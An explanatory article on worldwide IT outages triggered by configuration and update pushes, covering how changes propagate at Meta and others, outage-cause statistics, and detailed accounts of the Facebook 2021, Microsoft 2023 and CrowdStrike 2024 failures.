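# Global IT outages caused by automated configuration and update pushes

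## How one change reaches machines around the world

A large internet company runs its services on hundreds of thousands or millions of computers in data centres on several continents, and it sends them changes throughout the day. Some changes are new program code. Others are new settings or data, such as a limit on how many requests a server accepts, a list of addresses to block, or a switch that turns on a feature for users in one country. Sending new settings or data to many running machines at once is called a configuration push.

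Most pushes go unnoticed, but a few have taken down services across the world. Since 2021, faulty changes, or faults in the automation that makes them, have cut off Facebook, crashed Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security software, and disrupted Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare, which many other businesses rely on. Engineers call the number of machines, customers or regions that one faulty change can affect the blast radius. It depends heavily on the route the change takes.

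### The path of one setting

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has described how its engineers change settings through a system named Configerator. An engineer edits a source file, and a program compiles it into the file that servers will read. Configerator also holds raw files, which aren't compiled from source. Automation made about 89% of the changes to those raw files, according to BestHub, a technical site that summarised Facebook's 2015 account of the system.

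Next the change must pass a validator, an automated check that runs before the change takes effect. A simple validator might confirm that a time limit is a positive number or that a file has the expected format. By 2015 Facebook also required engineers to review one another's changes and ran automated canary tests, which try a change on a few machines first.

After that everything goes very fast. BestHub breaks the remaining delay into three steps: about 5 seconds to store the change in a shared repository, about 5 seconds for a program called a tracker to fetch it from there, and about 4.5 seconds for the tracker to write it to a distribution service named Zeus and for the change to spread to hundreds of thousands of servers worldwide. That adds up to 14.5 seconds on a quiet system and more on a busy one. Within the last step the change fans out: Zeus passes it to relays, the relays pass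 it to proxies in each cluster of servers, and a small program on each server copies the settings that its services use. A talk summary from PyCon (2016), a conference of Python programmers, put the usual delay "well below 30 seconds", which is looser but compatible. Each server keeps a local copy of its settings, so it can carry on if the network fails. (By the same logic, a server that loses its connection just after a bad push carries on with the bad settings.)

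*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015) described thousands of updates a day from thousands of engineers, and the system has grown since. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* introduced a new distribution method in which servers pass files to one another. It could handle updates of 100 megabytes, up from 5 under the old method, and one distributor could serve around 40,000 subscribers, up from 2,500. Large data files can now be sent through the same system as one-line switches. *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer's account for the company's @Scale engineering conference, reports that changes can reach more than a million servers within seconds. Over 99% of Meta's thousands of services receive settings this way, and at peak the company makes several sets of changes every second.

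Fifteen seconds is too short for a person to notice a rising error count, let alone trace it to a particular change. If a push goes everywhere at once, any protection has to come beforehand, from review, validators and tests.

### What a change can break

Operators divide their systems into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane carries users' traffic, such as web pages, photographs and email. The control plane configures and manages the data plane. It starts servers, decides which of them receive traffic, and distributes settings. If the control plane fails, the data plane can often keep running for a while on its last instructions, but nobody can change anything, even to make repairs. A more dramatic failure occurs when a working control plane promptly delivers a bad instruction to every machine it manages.

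Two older internet systems have repeatedly been involved in large outages. One is the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. A phone or laptop requests the address from a DNS server, stores it for a limited time, and then requests it again. If the address is missing or wrong, devices can't find the service, even if it is running normally.

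One level down, the tens of thousands of separate networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses traffic can reach through them. When a network withdraws an announcement, its neighbours stop sending traffic for those addresses and pass the withdrawal on, without anyone having to confirm it. On 20 February 2026, a change to how Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, managed addresses withdrew around 1,100 address blocks belonging to its customers. Financial Express (2026) reported that, by Cloudflare's count, the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes.

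The kernel is the core of a computer's operating system and has full control over the memory, the processor and the attached devices. When an ordinary application fails, the kernel closes it and the others keep running. Nothing does the same for the kernel, so a serious error there stops the whole machine, which then cannot download the correction.

### Why settings travel faster than code

The usual protection for program code is a staged rollout, in which the operator releases a change to a small group of machines, watches them, and widens the release in steps, which some companies call rings. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's process. A change can first run in a rehearsal environment that receives copies of real traffic. It then goes to a few machines or one small region, then to progressively larger groups. At each step the deployment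 system waits for a set period and uses a separate program, the Service Health Checker, to check whether the changed machines look healthy.

The checker can apply fixed limits, such as processor use below 90%, but it is more often useful to compare machines that have the change with similar machines that do not. Traffic rises every evening and falls every night, so a fixed limit will either raise false alarms at the peak or miss a real problem when traffic is low. A comparison removes most of this effect because traffic rises and falls in both groups at the same time.

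When a check fails, most of Meta's deployment systems perform a rollback, which returns the machines to the version they ran before. The others pause and call an engineer. Rollback takes little effort when only a few machines have the change, and it's a common repair, though less dominant than its reputation suggests. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that rolling back code resolved 8.9% of incidents and rolling back configuration resolved 6.3%. In another 13.0%, engineers fixed the configuration without rolling it back, for instance by switching off a feature or raising a limit. All of these repairs depend on the engineers' tools still working. Meta's engineers warn in @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* that a bad setting can disable the tools they need to find and reverse it.

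Meta sends settings everywhere at once mostly to help its developers work quickly. By default, Configerator pushes a change to all services within seconds, without the extensive testing that a new version of a program gets. In another @Scale talk, an engineer says this lets developers try things quickly but concedes that it can cause many reliability problems.

Operators have better reasons than convenience for rolling out settings faster than code. Settings are often the emergency controls, used to switch off a failing feature or move traffic away from a data center that is on fire, and a careful two-day rollout would be too slow. Some settings work only if all machines agree on them. New code usually requires a restart, which forces operators to deploy it somewhat gradually, whereas a running program can read a new setting without one. A poor reason is the habit of treating code as dangerous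 and data as harmless, since a setting selects which code runs, and a data file can send a program down a path that its tests never exercised.

Waiting also has drawbacks. KL and colleagues point out that some faults appear only after hours of traffic, and other changes queue behind the one under observation in the meantime. Checks also raise false alarms, each of which stops or reverses a good change. A false-positive rate of 12.1%, which Meta cut to 2.7% over one year, could lead an engineer in a hurry to prefer the faster route. Two senior engineers who classified 500 random failures by hand found the company's own figure only slightly too low.

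KL and colleagues also state that every code and configuration change entering Meta's production systems must now pass through the health checker. This seems to conflict with the talks about pushing changes to everything within seconds. But those talks also recount how Meta added safety measures over the years, so the company probably started with instant pushes and made the health check mandatory later.

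Security updates go out fastest. Once attackers have a working method, every hour the vendor spends watching a test group leaves other machines exposed, and the vendor usually knows that attacks are already happening. The pressure to skip the stages is therefore strongest for security software, which often runs in or close to the kernel, where an error does the most harm. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was a security update of this sort, and it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines by the count KL and colleagues cite.

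### How often changes cause outages

The largest published sample, now dated, is in Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which classifies thousands of the company's internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017 by trigger. Releases of program code triggered 37% of the outages and configuration pushes 31%, so Google's own changes account for about two thirds. Hardware triggered 2%, but this does not measure how often hardware fails, because Google builds its services to tolerate broken machines and the sample excludes hardware faults that never became outages.

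In an earlier study of more than 100 serious network failures, published in 2016, Google researchers similarly observed that a large number of the failures occurred while a person or program was carrying out a management operation on the network. *Incidents*, an essay on outage trends, quotes the passage.

The trigger of an outage can differ from its underlying cause. Google tallied underlying causes separately, and software faults led with 41%, followed by failures of the development process with 20%. A push can set off an outage by exposing a latent defect, a fault that may have been in the system for months but does nothing until particular conditions trigger it. A change can also do its damage long after engineers have stopped monitoring it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports a 2024 study in which He and colleagues analysed 256 incidents from four systems and found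 that 37.87% of the faulty changes had made the system less able to survive some later fault. Ordinary monitoring after a release misses these changes because the later fault may not occur for a long time. Counts of outages by trigger therefore tend to understate how much harm changes do.

There is less evidence from outside Google. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) took a year of public failure reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, dating from 2020, and sorted them by hand into seven kinds of cause. Configuration errors were the most common cause, and their lead was widest among outages that struck several regions at once. Heavy load and failing machines were also leading causes of outages within one region. This is useful evidence about global outages, but the records are incomplete. No cause was stated for 46% of the events, and the researchers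 had to leave out AWS, which gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, asked data-centre operators about their most recent outage with a noticeable impact, and 45% of the 96 who answered blamed power (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026, *Annual outage analysis 2026*). That question was about data-centre facilities. When the institute asked 403 respondents for the most common cause of any IT service outage over three years, 23% named networking, 21% power, and 18% IT systems and software.

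Among 122 respondents who described major network outages, 41% named a failure of configuration or change management as a common cause, as did 51% of the 74 who described major system or software outages. These percentages are not shares of outages, because respondents could choose up to three causes, and they are based on recollection rather than investigation. The network figure was nine percentage points lower than a year earlier. Donnellan and colleagues' list of ten major outages in 2025 suggests that configuration matters most at large cloud and internet infrastructure providers. They attribute four of the ten to software or configuration errors, and three of those four were at Azure, AWS and Cloudflare.

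None of these figures is a failure rate per change. An operator that makes several changes a second and has a handful of serious outages a year has a tiny failure rate per change, but a single failure can affect machines around the world.

Some major outages in 2026 had physical causes rather than bad pushes. A vendor named Control Plane, which keeps a public tracker of cloud outages, counted 18 that it considered major at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November. Financial Express described nine of them. Five came from power or cooling failures, and two from physical damage to AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the tracker attributes to drone strikes. The other two were software or configuration problems: a software or automation fault at Azure in April and Cloudflare's withdrawn addresses in February. These nine are only half the total,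 and the newspaper chose them, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of outages each cause produced. A few days after the count ended, a hardware fault in a JPMorgan Chase data centre delayed payments at several US banks, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026).

The seven physical failures were long. The two at Azure each lasted more than 20 hours, and both Middle Eastern regions were still out of service in November. But each failure affected only one region or part of one. Customers elsewhere could lose a bank's app if the bank ran its systems in that region, but the cloud company's other regions kept working. Of the nine outages, only Cloudflare's was not tied to a particular region.

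Some changes involve hardware as well as software. On 13 November 2026, US authorities stopped flights nationwide after a routine router replacement in Arkansas, when a flood of data destabilised 17 of the country's 22 regional air traffic control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Five days later, AP's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had paused further installations of the routers. Investigators had not determined the root cause by the time of the pause.

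## Facebook, October 2021: a maintenance command disconnects the backbone

Routine network maintenance also took Facebook offline on 4 October 2021, along with Instagram, WhatsApp and the Oculus virtual-reality service, everywhere in the world for about six hours. Madory, in *Facebook’s historic outage, explained*, an analysis for the network-monitoring company Kentik, multiplied the 3.5 billion users the company claimed by at least five and a half hours and got more than 1.2 trillion person-minutes of lost service. That is a ceiling, since only a fraction of those people would have had an app open at any moment. (Exactly five and a half hours would also give slightly less, about 1.16 trillion.)

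In its first statement, Facebook (2021) attributed the outage to a faulty configuration change on its own routers and ruled out an attack. The next day, the company (renamed Meta later that month) published a longer account, which is the source of most public knowledge of what happened inside the company.

### The command and the audit tool

The backbone is Facebook's private long-distance network, tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that link its data centres. The largest data centres store the data and do the heavy computing. Smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens the app, their phone contacts the nearest small facility, which requests the feed from a large data centre over the backbone and sends it to the phone. Without the backbone, a small facility can't fetch data from the large data centres, even if it has power and a working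 internet connection.

Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router's software. During one of these jobs, according to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess the available capacity took down every connection in the backbone.

Facebook had an audit tool that checked such commands and should have stopped dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The capacity command caused the outage. The bug couldn't have caused it alone, because it was harmless until a dangerous command was issued. Retellings often conflate the two. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* describes both correctly but then states that the bug "started it all".

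Meta's written accounts leave out the text of the command, the nature of the bug and how long it had been in the audit tool. They also don't make clear whether a person or a program issued the command. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a company spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add to its blog post.

The written accounts also do not explain how a request for information could switch anything off. One clue is the title of a Meta engineer's conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Draining a router means moving traffic away from it, normally so that engineers can work on it safely. If the command drained every router at once, the traffic had nowhere to go, even though no cable or machine had broken. The talk's abstract mentions only configuration changes that resulted from maintenance commands, so this reading rests largely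 on the word "drained" in the title.

It is also unclear how much of the network one command could reach. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes two fundamentally different backbone networks, Classic and Express. Classic connects the data centres to the sites where Meta's network connects to outside carriers. The 2021 account mentions a single backbone and does not state whether both networks went down or whether the separation between them gave any protection.

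Two security specialists criticised the company in Communications of the ACM. Johnny Young, formerly of IBM's cloud division, argued that if one command can take down a network, so can one intruder. Fred Cohen, who runs a risk-management consultancy, called Facebook negligent. Negligence is hard to judge from Facebook's brief account, because nobody outside the company knows what other safeguards existed. Cohen made a stronger, narrower point that all tools have bugs, so an action with such large consequences needs more than one barrier. Facebook's account mentions only the audit tool.

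### Why working DNS servers disappeared

The smaller facilities also house Facebook's authoritative DNS servers, which hold the official addresses for facebook.com and the company's other names. The rest of the internet finds these servers through BGP announcements. Facebook treated a failure to reach the data centres as a sign of an unhealthy network connection, so it had set the servers to withdraw their announcements when that happened. They did so automatically when the backbone went down.

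This rule makes sense when one site fails. Suppose a digger cuts the cable that joins a facility in Marseille to the backbone. The DNS server there still runs, and nearby networks still send it queries because it is the closest. But its information may be out of date, and it could direct people to a facility that can't load their feeds. If the server withdraws its announcement, those networks send their queries to the next-closest Facebook site, which announces the same addresses (an arrangement called anycast). Someone in Marseille might wait a few milliseconds longer but probably wouldn't notice.

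On 4 October every site lost contact with the data centres at about the same time. Each one followed the rule, so there was no next-closest site to take over. A server that tests only its own connection to the data centres can't distinguish a cut cable in Marseille from a worldwide backbone failure, and it responds to both in the same way. The rule works only when failures are local. Facebook's DNS servers were still running, but the internet had no usable route to them.

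Network engineers argued about the rule that week on the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators. In a message quoted by Hank (2021), Jon Lewis objected that the layout of the network is outside a DNS server's role and shouldn't lead it to withdraw routes. Michael Thomas, quoted by Mark (2021), thought withdrawal made sense for an anycast server that had lost contact with its back end. Hank complained that all the public accounts, including Facebook's, were so vague that everyone was guessing.

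Lewis's objection probably goes too far. Single sites lose their connections much more often than whole backbones do, and the rule protects users each time. An operator can keep most of that benefit by capping how many sites may withdraw at once, or by having a few sites always announce their addresses. Users would then get slightly stale DNS answers in a worldwide failure, which is better than getting none.

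Better DNS wouldn't have kept Facebook running, though. Woodcock (2021), in *facebook outage*, a message to a mailing list about outages, hoped that the company would add one or two independent DNS servers. With them, phones would have received an address, connected to a small facility, and waited for a feed that couldn't cross the backbone. Measurements in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, by ThousandEyes, another network-monitoring company, support this by showing that errors from Facebook's services began before DNS failed. The withdrawal also disabled tools that Facebook's engineers needed and sent a flood of failed requests through the rest of the internet.

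### What others measured

Facebook's longer account gave no clock times, but other networks could see its routes change. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that Madory dated the first change to about 15:39 UTC, late morning on the US east coast. ThousandEyes found that Facebook withdrew hundreds of routes at that minute and soon restored most of them, but not the ones to its DNS servers. The withdrawn address blocks contained all four of Facebook's name servers, according to Qrator Labs' *When giants fall there is always an aftershock* (2021). Davies examined public routing records for RIPE Labs, a site run by Europe's internet address registry, and found that they showed no route to one key block by 15:53:47.

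Some routes to Facebook remained during the outage, so the popular description that it vanished from the internet is a little too strong. Mark wrote that his own network continued to carry traffic to Facebook in various locations. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Cloudflare's same-day analysis, Martinho and Strickx also found that other Facebook addresses still had routes, although these were of little use without DNS. The routing table they printed contained a wider announcement that covered one of the missing DNS blocks, so traffic for those name servers could apparently still enter Facebook's network, but it got no answer.

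The failure affected users almost immediately because Facebook's DNS answers expired within minutes. Resolvers, the DNS servers that internet providers and companies such as Google run for their users, store an address only for as long as the site's owner allows. Facebook allowed between one and five minutes, according to Verisign's *Observations on Resolver Behavior During DNS Outages*. Such short limits let a company redirect its users quickly, but they also meant that five minutes into the DNS failure, resolvers that obeyed them had no Facebook addresses left.

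Apps that received an error tried again, often within moments, and people reloaded pages or restarted apps on their phones. Martinho and Strickx reported that resolvers were handling 30 times more queries than usual. *What happened on the Internet during the Facebook outage*, a later Cloudflare analysis by Martinho and Zejnilovic, put failed answers from Cloudflare's own resolver at about 60 times the average. The resolver still answered most queries in around 10 milliseconds.

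Verisign operates the DNS servers for all names ending in .com and .net, one level above Facebook's own. Those servers normally receive about 7,000 queries a second for Facebook's main domains. During the outage, the rate passed 900,000. Verisign's servers answered correctly throughout, but they could only refer resolvers to Facebook's name servers, which were unreachable.

The query rate kept climbing throughout the outage, and Verisign's engineers couldn't explain why. They compared it with an unrelated experiment on domain names used by a network of hijacked computers. Each name drew about 50 queries a second at its peak when their servers gave valid answers, but the rate for a single name rose to 60,000 when the servers returned errors. No Facebook users were involved in that experiment, so repeated queries from the resolvers themselves must account for much of the increase. The relevant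 internet standard, from 1998, makes it optional for resolvers to cache recent lookup failures, and Verisign proposed making it compulsory.

The outage also slowed other companies' websites that carried a Facebook "like" button or advertisement. Martinho and Zejnilovic examined about 400 domains that embed Facebook's scripts and found that pages took 1.5 times as long to load. For many people outside the United States, the biggest loss was WhatsApp. Madory told Communications of the ACM that when his family lived in Spain, they used it for all contact with his sons' school and sports teams.

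### Why the repair took six hours

Undoing one bad command on a router can take minutes if engineers can log in to it, but Facebook's couldn't because they normally connected to the data centres over the network that had just failed. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment when the main one is down, was down as well, and the company hasn't explained why in its written accounts. Losing DNS also broke many of the internal programs that engineers would have used to find the fault, a dependence that has slowed repairs in other outages too. An employee quoted by NBC, and then by CircleID's *Numerous Lessons We Can Learn From the Facebook Outage and Its Mistakes* (2021), described a workplace with no internal tools where everyone was standing around.

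Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are designed to be hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers had to wait for special access procedures to be activated before they could confirm the problem and restore the backbone.

Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* added that the key-card system had stopped working. Facebook's account doesn't mention key cards. One contributor to *Disaster Recovery Process*, a discussion on the NANOG list, warned that a report that some employees couldn't enter their offices had become, as people repeated it, a claim that nobody could get in to fix Facebook. Some badges may well have failed, but there is no good evidence that this kept repair crews out of the data centres.

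Facebook didn't say how long each stage of the six-hour outage took, but routing records allow a rough estimate. Martinho and Strickx saw Facebook's BGP activity resume at around 21:00 UTC, about five hours and twenty minutes after the trouble began. Woodcock saw the first DNS answers at about 21:05, and facebook.com worked again on Cloudflare's resolver at 21:20. Facebook therefore spent most of the outage diagnosing the fault, getting people to the equipment and restoring the backbone. ThousandEyes measured more than seven hours of downtime for the apps, which suggests that service remained patchy for over an hour after DNS recovered.

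Part of that delay was deliberate. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden jump back could have overloaded electrical systems or endangered the caches, which hold copies of frequently requested data so that databases don't have to answer every request. Facebook's engineers brought the load back gradually, as they had practised in "storm drills", in which they take a service, a data centre or an entire region offline on purpose. They had never practised losing the whole backbone, but the drills had taught them how to restore load, and no further large failure followed.

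Facebook concluded that strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is a fair argument for locked buildings and tamper-resistant routers, since the company has to keep intruders out every day. It is less convincing for the out-of-band network, because the company said this network was down, and security may explain only why such a network is hard to get into.

Meta later tightened its control over large-scale network changes through a programme it set up because changes were reaching the network by various means, some without enough protection (Meta, 2024). It now tests every change to its data centres' routing rules on a simulated network when an engineer submits it, and checks, among other things, whether traffic can be drained safely. Meta updates network switches in stages and stops the rollout if too many devices in one stage fail their health checks (its example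 is 5%). Most of these measures concern equipment inside data centres. It is unclear from the article whether a command like the one in 2021 would now go through the same stages.

A more recent near-miss offers better evidence of progress. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a faulty update caused the program that runs services in a data centre to stop jobs it should have left alone. One was a data store that the program itself needed, so the program broke too, and engineers couldn't reverse the update in the normal way. But the staged rollout had reached only one data centre. The engineers moved users elsewhere, so most people had only a short interruption, and restarted the program with a recovery tool built for this situation.

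### Microsoft, January 2023: one router's message to all the others

Microsoft had a similar failure on 25 January 2023. An engineer was adding capacity to the company's wide-area network in Madrid, according to Network Computing's *Breaking down the recent Microsoft Cloud Services outage*. This network links Microsoft's data centres to one another and to the internet. The job included changing one router's address. Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted by ZDNET, attributes the outage to a command given to that router during the change.

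Routers inside a large network constantly exchange information about which links are working, and each one uses it to calculate a table of where to send traffic. The command was supposed to clear a database of this information. On this router, it also sent messages to every other router in the network, and all of them began recalculating their tables. Until they finished, they couldn't forward traffic correctly. Customers around the world lost access to Azure, Outlook, Teams and other services.

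The same command behaves differently on routers from different manufacturers, and Microsoft hadn't fully tested it on this router. ITPro Today's *A Deep Dive into the Recent Microsoft Cloud Services Outage* describes the four steps that should have caught the problem: testing in a network emulator, testing in a lab, reviewing the results and the rollout and rollback plans, and then rolling out with access to only one device at a time. Microsoft had changed the procedure before the scheduled work and didn't repeat the tests.

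The fourth step couldn't have contained this fault, because the engineer needed to change only one device, and that device passed the problem on to all the others within moments. Working on one machine at a time limits the damage only if a change stays on the machine where the engineer makes it. In a network whose routers continually update one another, engineers have to confirm beforehand, in the emulator or the laboratory, that it will.

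Microsoft dated the start of the disruption to 07:08 UTC, and Kentik's *Digging Into the Recent Azure Outage* measured it from outside at 07:09. Microsoft's monitoring detected it at 07:12. When engineers identified the command at 08:20, the network was already recovering automatically. Most regions and services were back by 09:00. ThousandEyes' *Internet Report Episode 50* estimated that the worst part lasted about 90 minutes.

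Microsoft's outage was far shorter than Facebook's, probably mainly because its routers only had to finish a calculation. Facebook's backbone stayed down until people could get inside the buildings and intervene.

Microsoft's recovery still took a long time to complete. The disruption had paused the automated systems that remove unhealthy devices and spread traffic efficiently across the network. As a result, some paths began losing more data at 09:35, and the network fully recovered only at 12:43, after engineers had restarted the systems by hand.

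Microsoft afterwards blocked potentially high-impact commands from running on its network devices and required engineers to follow its safe-change rules for every command. The second measure is probably more important, because engineers can only block commands they already know to be dangerous.

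## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a content update crashes Windows computers

On 19 July 2024 a faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed its customers' Windows computers, whereas the network failures at Facebook and Microsoft had left users' computers intact. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected Windows devices, less than 1% of the total according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But companies tend to buy software like CrowdStrike's for computers they depend on, and the outage disrupted airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals.

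### How the Falcon sensor gets its rules

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called the sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor watches for behaviour typical of an attack, and part of it runs as a driver inside the kernel. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code by releasing new versions. Between versions, it sends out data files, called Rapid Response Content, with rules that describe suspicious behaviour. The faulty update was one of these files.

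CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, describes the parts involved:

- A Template Type is like a blank form. It belongs to the sensor's code and has a fixed set of fields, one for each fact that the sensor can supply about an event.
- A Template Instance is a completed form. In each field, an engineer enters either a pattern that the fact must match or a wildcard, which accepts anything.
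- A Channel File carries a bundle of Template Instances to the sensors.
- The Content Interpreter, inside the sensor, compares events on the computer with the patterns.
- The Content Validator checks a Channel File before release. It works from a separate definitions file, which lists how many inputs each Template Type uses.

CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to the rule files. An airline that ran an older sensor on its check-in computers still received the new rules at the same time as everyone else, provided the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

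### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor on 28 February 2024, with a new Template Type for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. CrowdStrike delivered the rules for this Template Type in Channel File 291. The definitions file listed 21 inputs for the Template Type, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

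The mismatch did no harm as long as field 21 held a wildcard, because the interpreter then did not read the value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases used a hand-made Channel File with a wildcard in that field. A stress test on 5 March used an instance that matched any possible value. The company released its first real instance the same day and three more between 8 and 24 April, all with the wildcard. These instances worked as expected, but they did not test field 21 because none of them used it.

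A simplified example with invented values shows what changed in July. In it, the definitions file lists three fields, but the sensor supplies only two values.

| Field | Value from the sensor | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | print-queue | starts with "print" | starts with "print" |
| 2 | editor.exe | anything | anything |
| 3 | none | anything | "admin" |

Under the earlier rule, the interpreter compares field 1 and stops. The new rule requires a real comparison in field 3, so the interpreter tries to fetch a third value and instead reads whatever is in the next piece of memory.

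On 19 July CrowdStrike added two Template Instances to Channel File 291, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. The validator approved that instance because the definitions file listed 21 inputs. On each computer that had received the file, the interpreter tried to read the missing 21st value at the next named-pipe event.

CrowdStrike printed a record of one crashed computer's memory, which makes it possible to follow the error byte by byte:

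1. The interpreter kept a list of 20 addresses, one for each value. Each address took up 8 bytes.
2. Programmers number the positions in such a list from 0, so the 20 addresses occupied positions 0 to 19. The new rule needed position 20.
3. Position 20 begins 20 × 8 = 160 bytes after the start of the list, which is the first byte beyond its end.
4. The interpreter found the number ffffd6030000006a there (in hexadecimal) and treated it as the address of a piece of text.
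5. The code checked whether the address was zero, a common sign of a missing value. It wasn't zero, so the interpreter went ahead and tried to read from it. There was no valid memory at that address, and Windows stopped.

The addresses in the record also suggest that the bad number came from the sensor's entry for the first value, which sat in memory just past the list and began with the length of a text. The number's final digits, 6a, are 106 in decimal, so the interpreter apparently read a text length, with some leftover bytes in front of it, as a memory address. Other computers had other data in memory, and CrowdStrike notes that their crash records varied.

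CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle errors from bad rules, but it couldn't handle this kind of memory fault. The crash record includes Windows' standard explanation that a program's usual error handling can't protect against such a fault. Because the interpreter ran in the kernel, the fault crashed the whole computer.

The update file contained a rule about a 21st value, which the sensor never supplied. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) instead says that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21, which makes it sound as if the file contained one value too many.

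Linux and Mac computers were unaffected because they don't use the faulty file, Channel File 291, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. The outage is therefore not evidence that Falcon was safer on those systems.

### Why restarting did not help

The sensor saves its Channel Files to disk, so the faulty file was still there after a crash. Its driver loads early in Windows startup, which lets it catch malware that runs before ordinary programs. When an affected computer restarted, the driver loaded the saved rules, a named-pipe event occurred, and the computer crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million systems were caught in restart loops.

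CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, which protected computers that had been switched off or disconnected but did little for those already in a loop. Many of those crashed before they could download the correction, as aggregoctt's *Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe* explains.

Remote-repair tools usually run inside Windows, so they don't work if it can't start properly. Without them, a technician had to go to the computer, start it in a limited mode that doesn't load the driver, and delete the file. The work was simple, but ten minutes on each of 8.5 million machines would come to about 1.4 million hours. Facebook's engineers in 2021 had to restore one company's network, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to find and repair their own computers in airports, offices and data centres around the world.

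The time of the release affected who noticed the problems first. It was early afternoon in Sydney, and users in Australia reported the first problems, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. On the US east coast it was just after midnight, so many office computers were presumably off and would have been spared, unlike servers, which run all night.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives the only systematic measure of the recovery. The number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. This number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 29 July figure is close to a full recovery.

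ITPro reported the first figure as 97% of affected devices, which overstates the progress. CrowdStrike was counting all its Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. If half of the machines had crashed, for example, a 3% shortfall across all sensors would mean 6% of the crashed machines were still down after five days.

### What it cost

Delta Air Lines had the worst disruption of any US airline. It cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). ITPro puts Delta's cancellations at 5,000. Passengers slept on airport floors, and staff had frozen screens. Most other airlines restarted their systems within hours and were running normally within a few days. Delta had to reset 40,000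 servers by hand, according to ITPro.

Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million, including lost revenue and customer compensation. That is roughly $500 per affected customer, which is plausible for a cancelled flight with a refund or a hotel room, but Delta is suing CrowdStrike and so has a reason to estimate high.

ITPro gives an estimate of $5.4 billion for all affected companies, without saying who made it or how. If both this estimate and Delta's figure were right, Delta alone would account for more than 9% of the total. That seems high because the outage hit thousands of companies, so the total may cover only some of them or leave out some kinds of loss.

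Adding up individual claims wouldn't give a reliable total, because the same loss can appear in more than one company's accounts. In Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, an insurer argues that it owes United nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

Hospitals' losses can't be identified in these dollar figures. An estimate of lost revenue would also mostly miss the harm from a postponed operation or a nurse working without electronic records.

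CrowdStrike was still paying for the outage in the three months to 30 April 2026, when it spent $18.1 million on legal and other related costs, after insurance, according to its quarterly report to investors. It kept most of its customers, though it had to offer discounts and extra services, and some sales took longer to close.

### The six findings

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings about the failure. The company had made most of the corrections by the time it published the analysis, less than three weeks after the outage.

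| Finding | Correction | Timing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's build tools did not compare the number of inputs in the definitions file with the number in the sensor's code. | The build tools now make this comparison. They found no other Template Type with a wrong count. | In use from 27 July |
| The interpreter did not check whether a value lay inside the list before reading it. | The interpreter now checks this, and also checks the length of the list. The code now supplies all 21 inputs. | Check added 25 July; release to customers due by 9 August |
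| The tests used too narrow a range of rules. | Automated tests now put a specific pattern in every field of every Template Type. | Complete by 6 August |
| The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. | The validator now accepts only a wildcard in field 21. A broader check rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies. | Wildcard limit in place by 6 August; broader check due by 19 August |
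| CrowdStrike did not test each new Template Instance in the interpreter. | CrowdStrike now tests every new instance before release. | Complete by 6 August |
| Template Instances had no staged rollout. | CrowdStrike now releases them in rings and lets customers control when and where they arrive. | Complete by 6 August |

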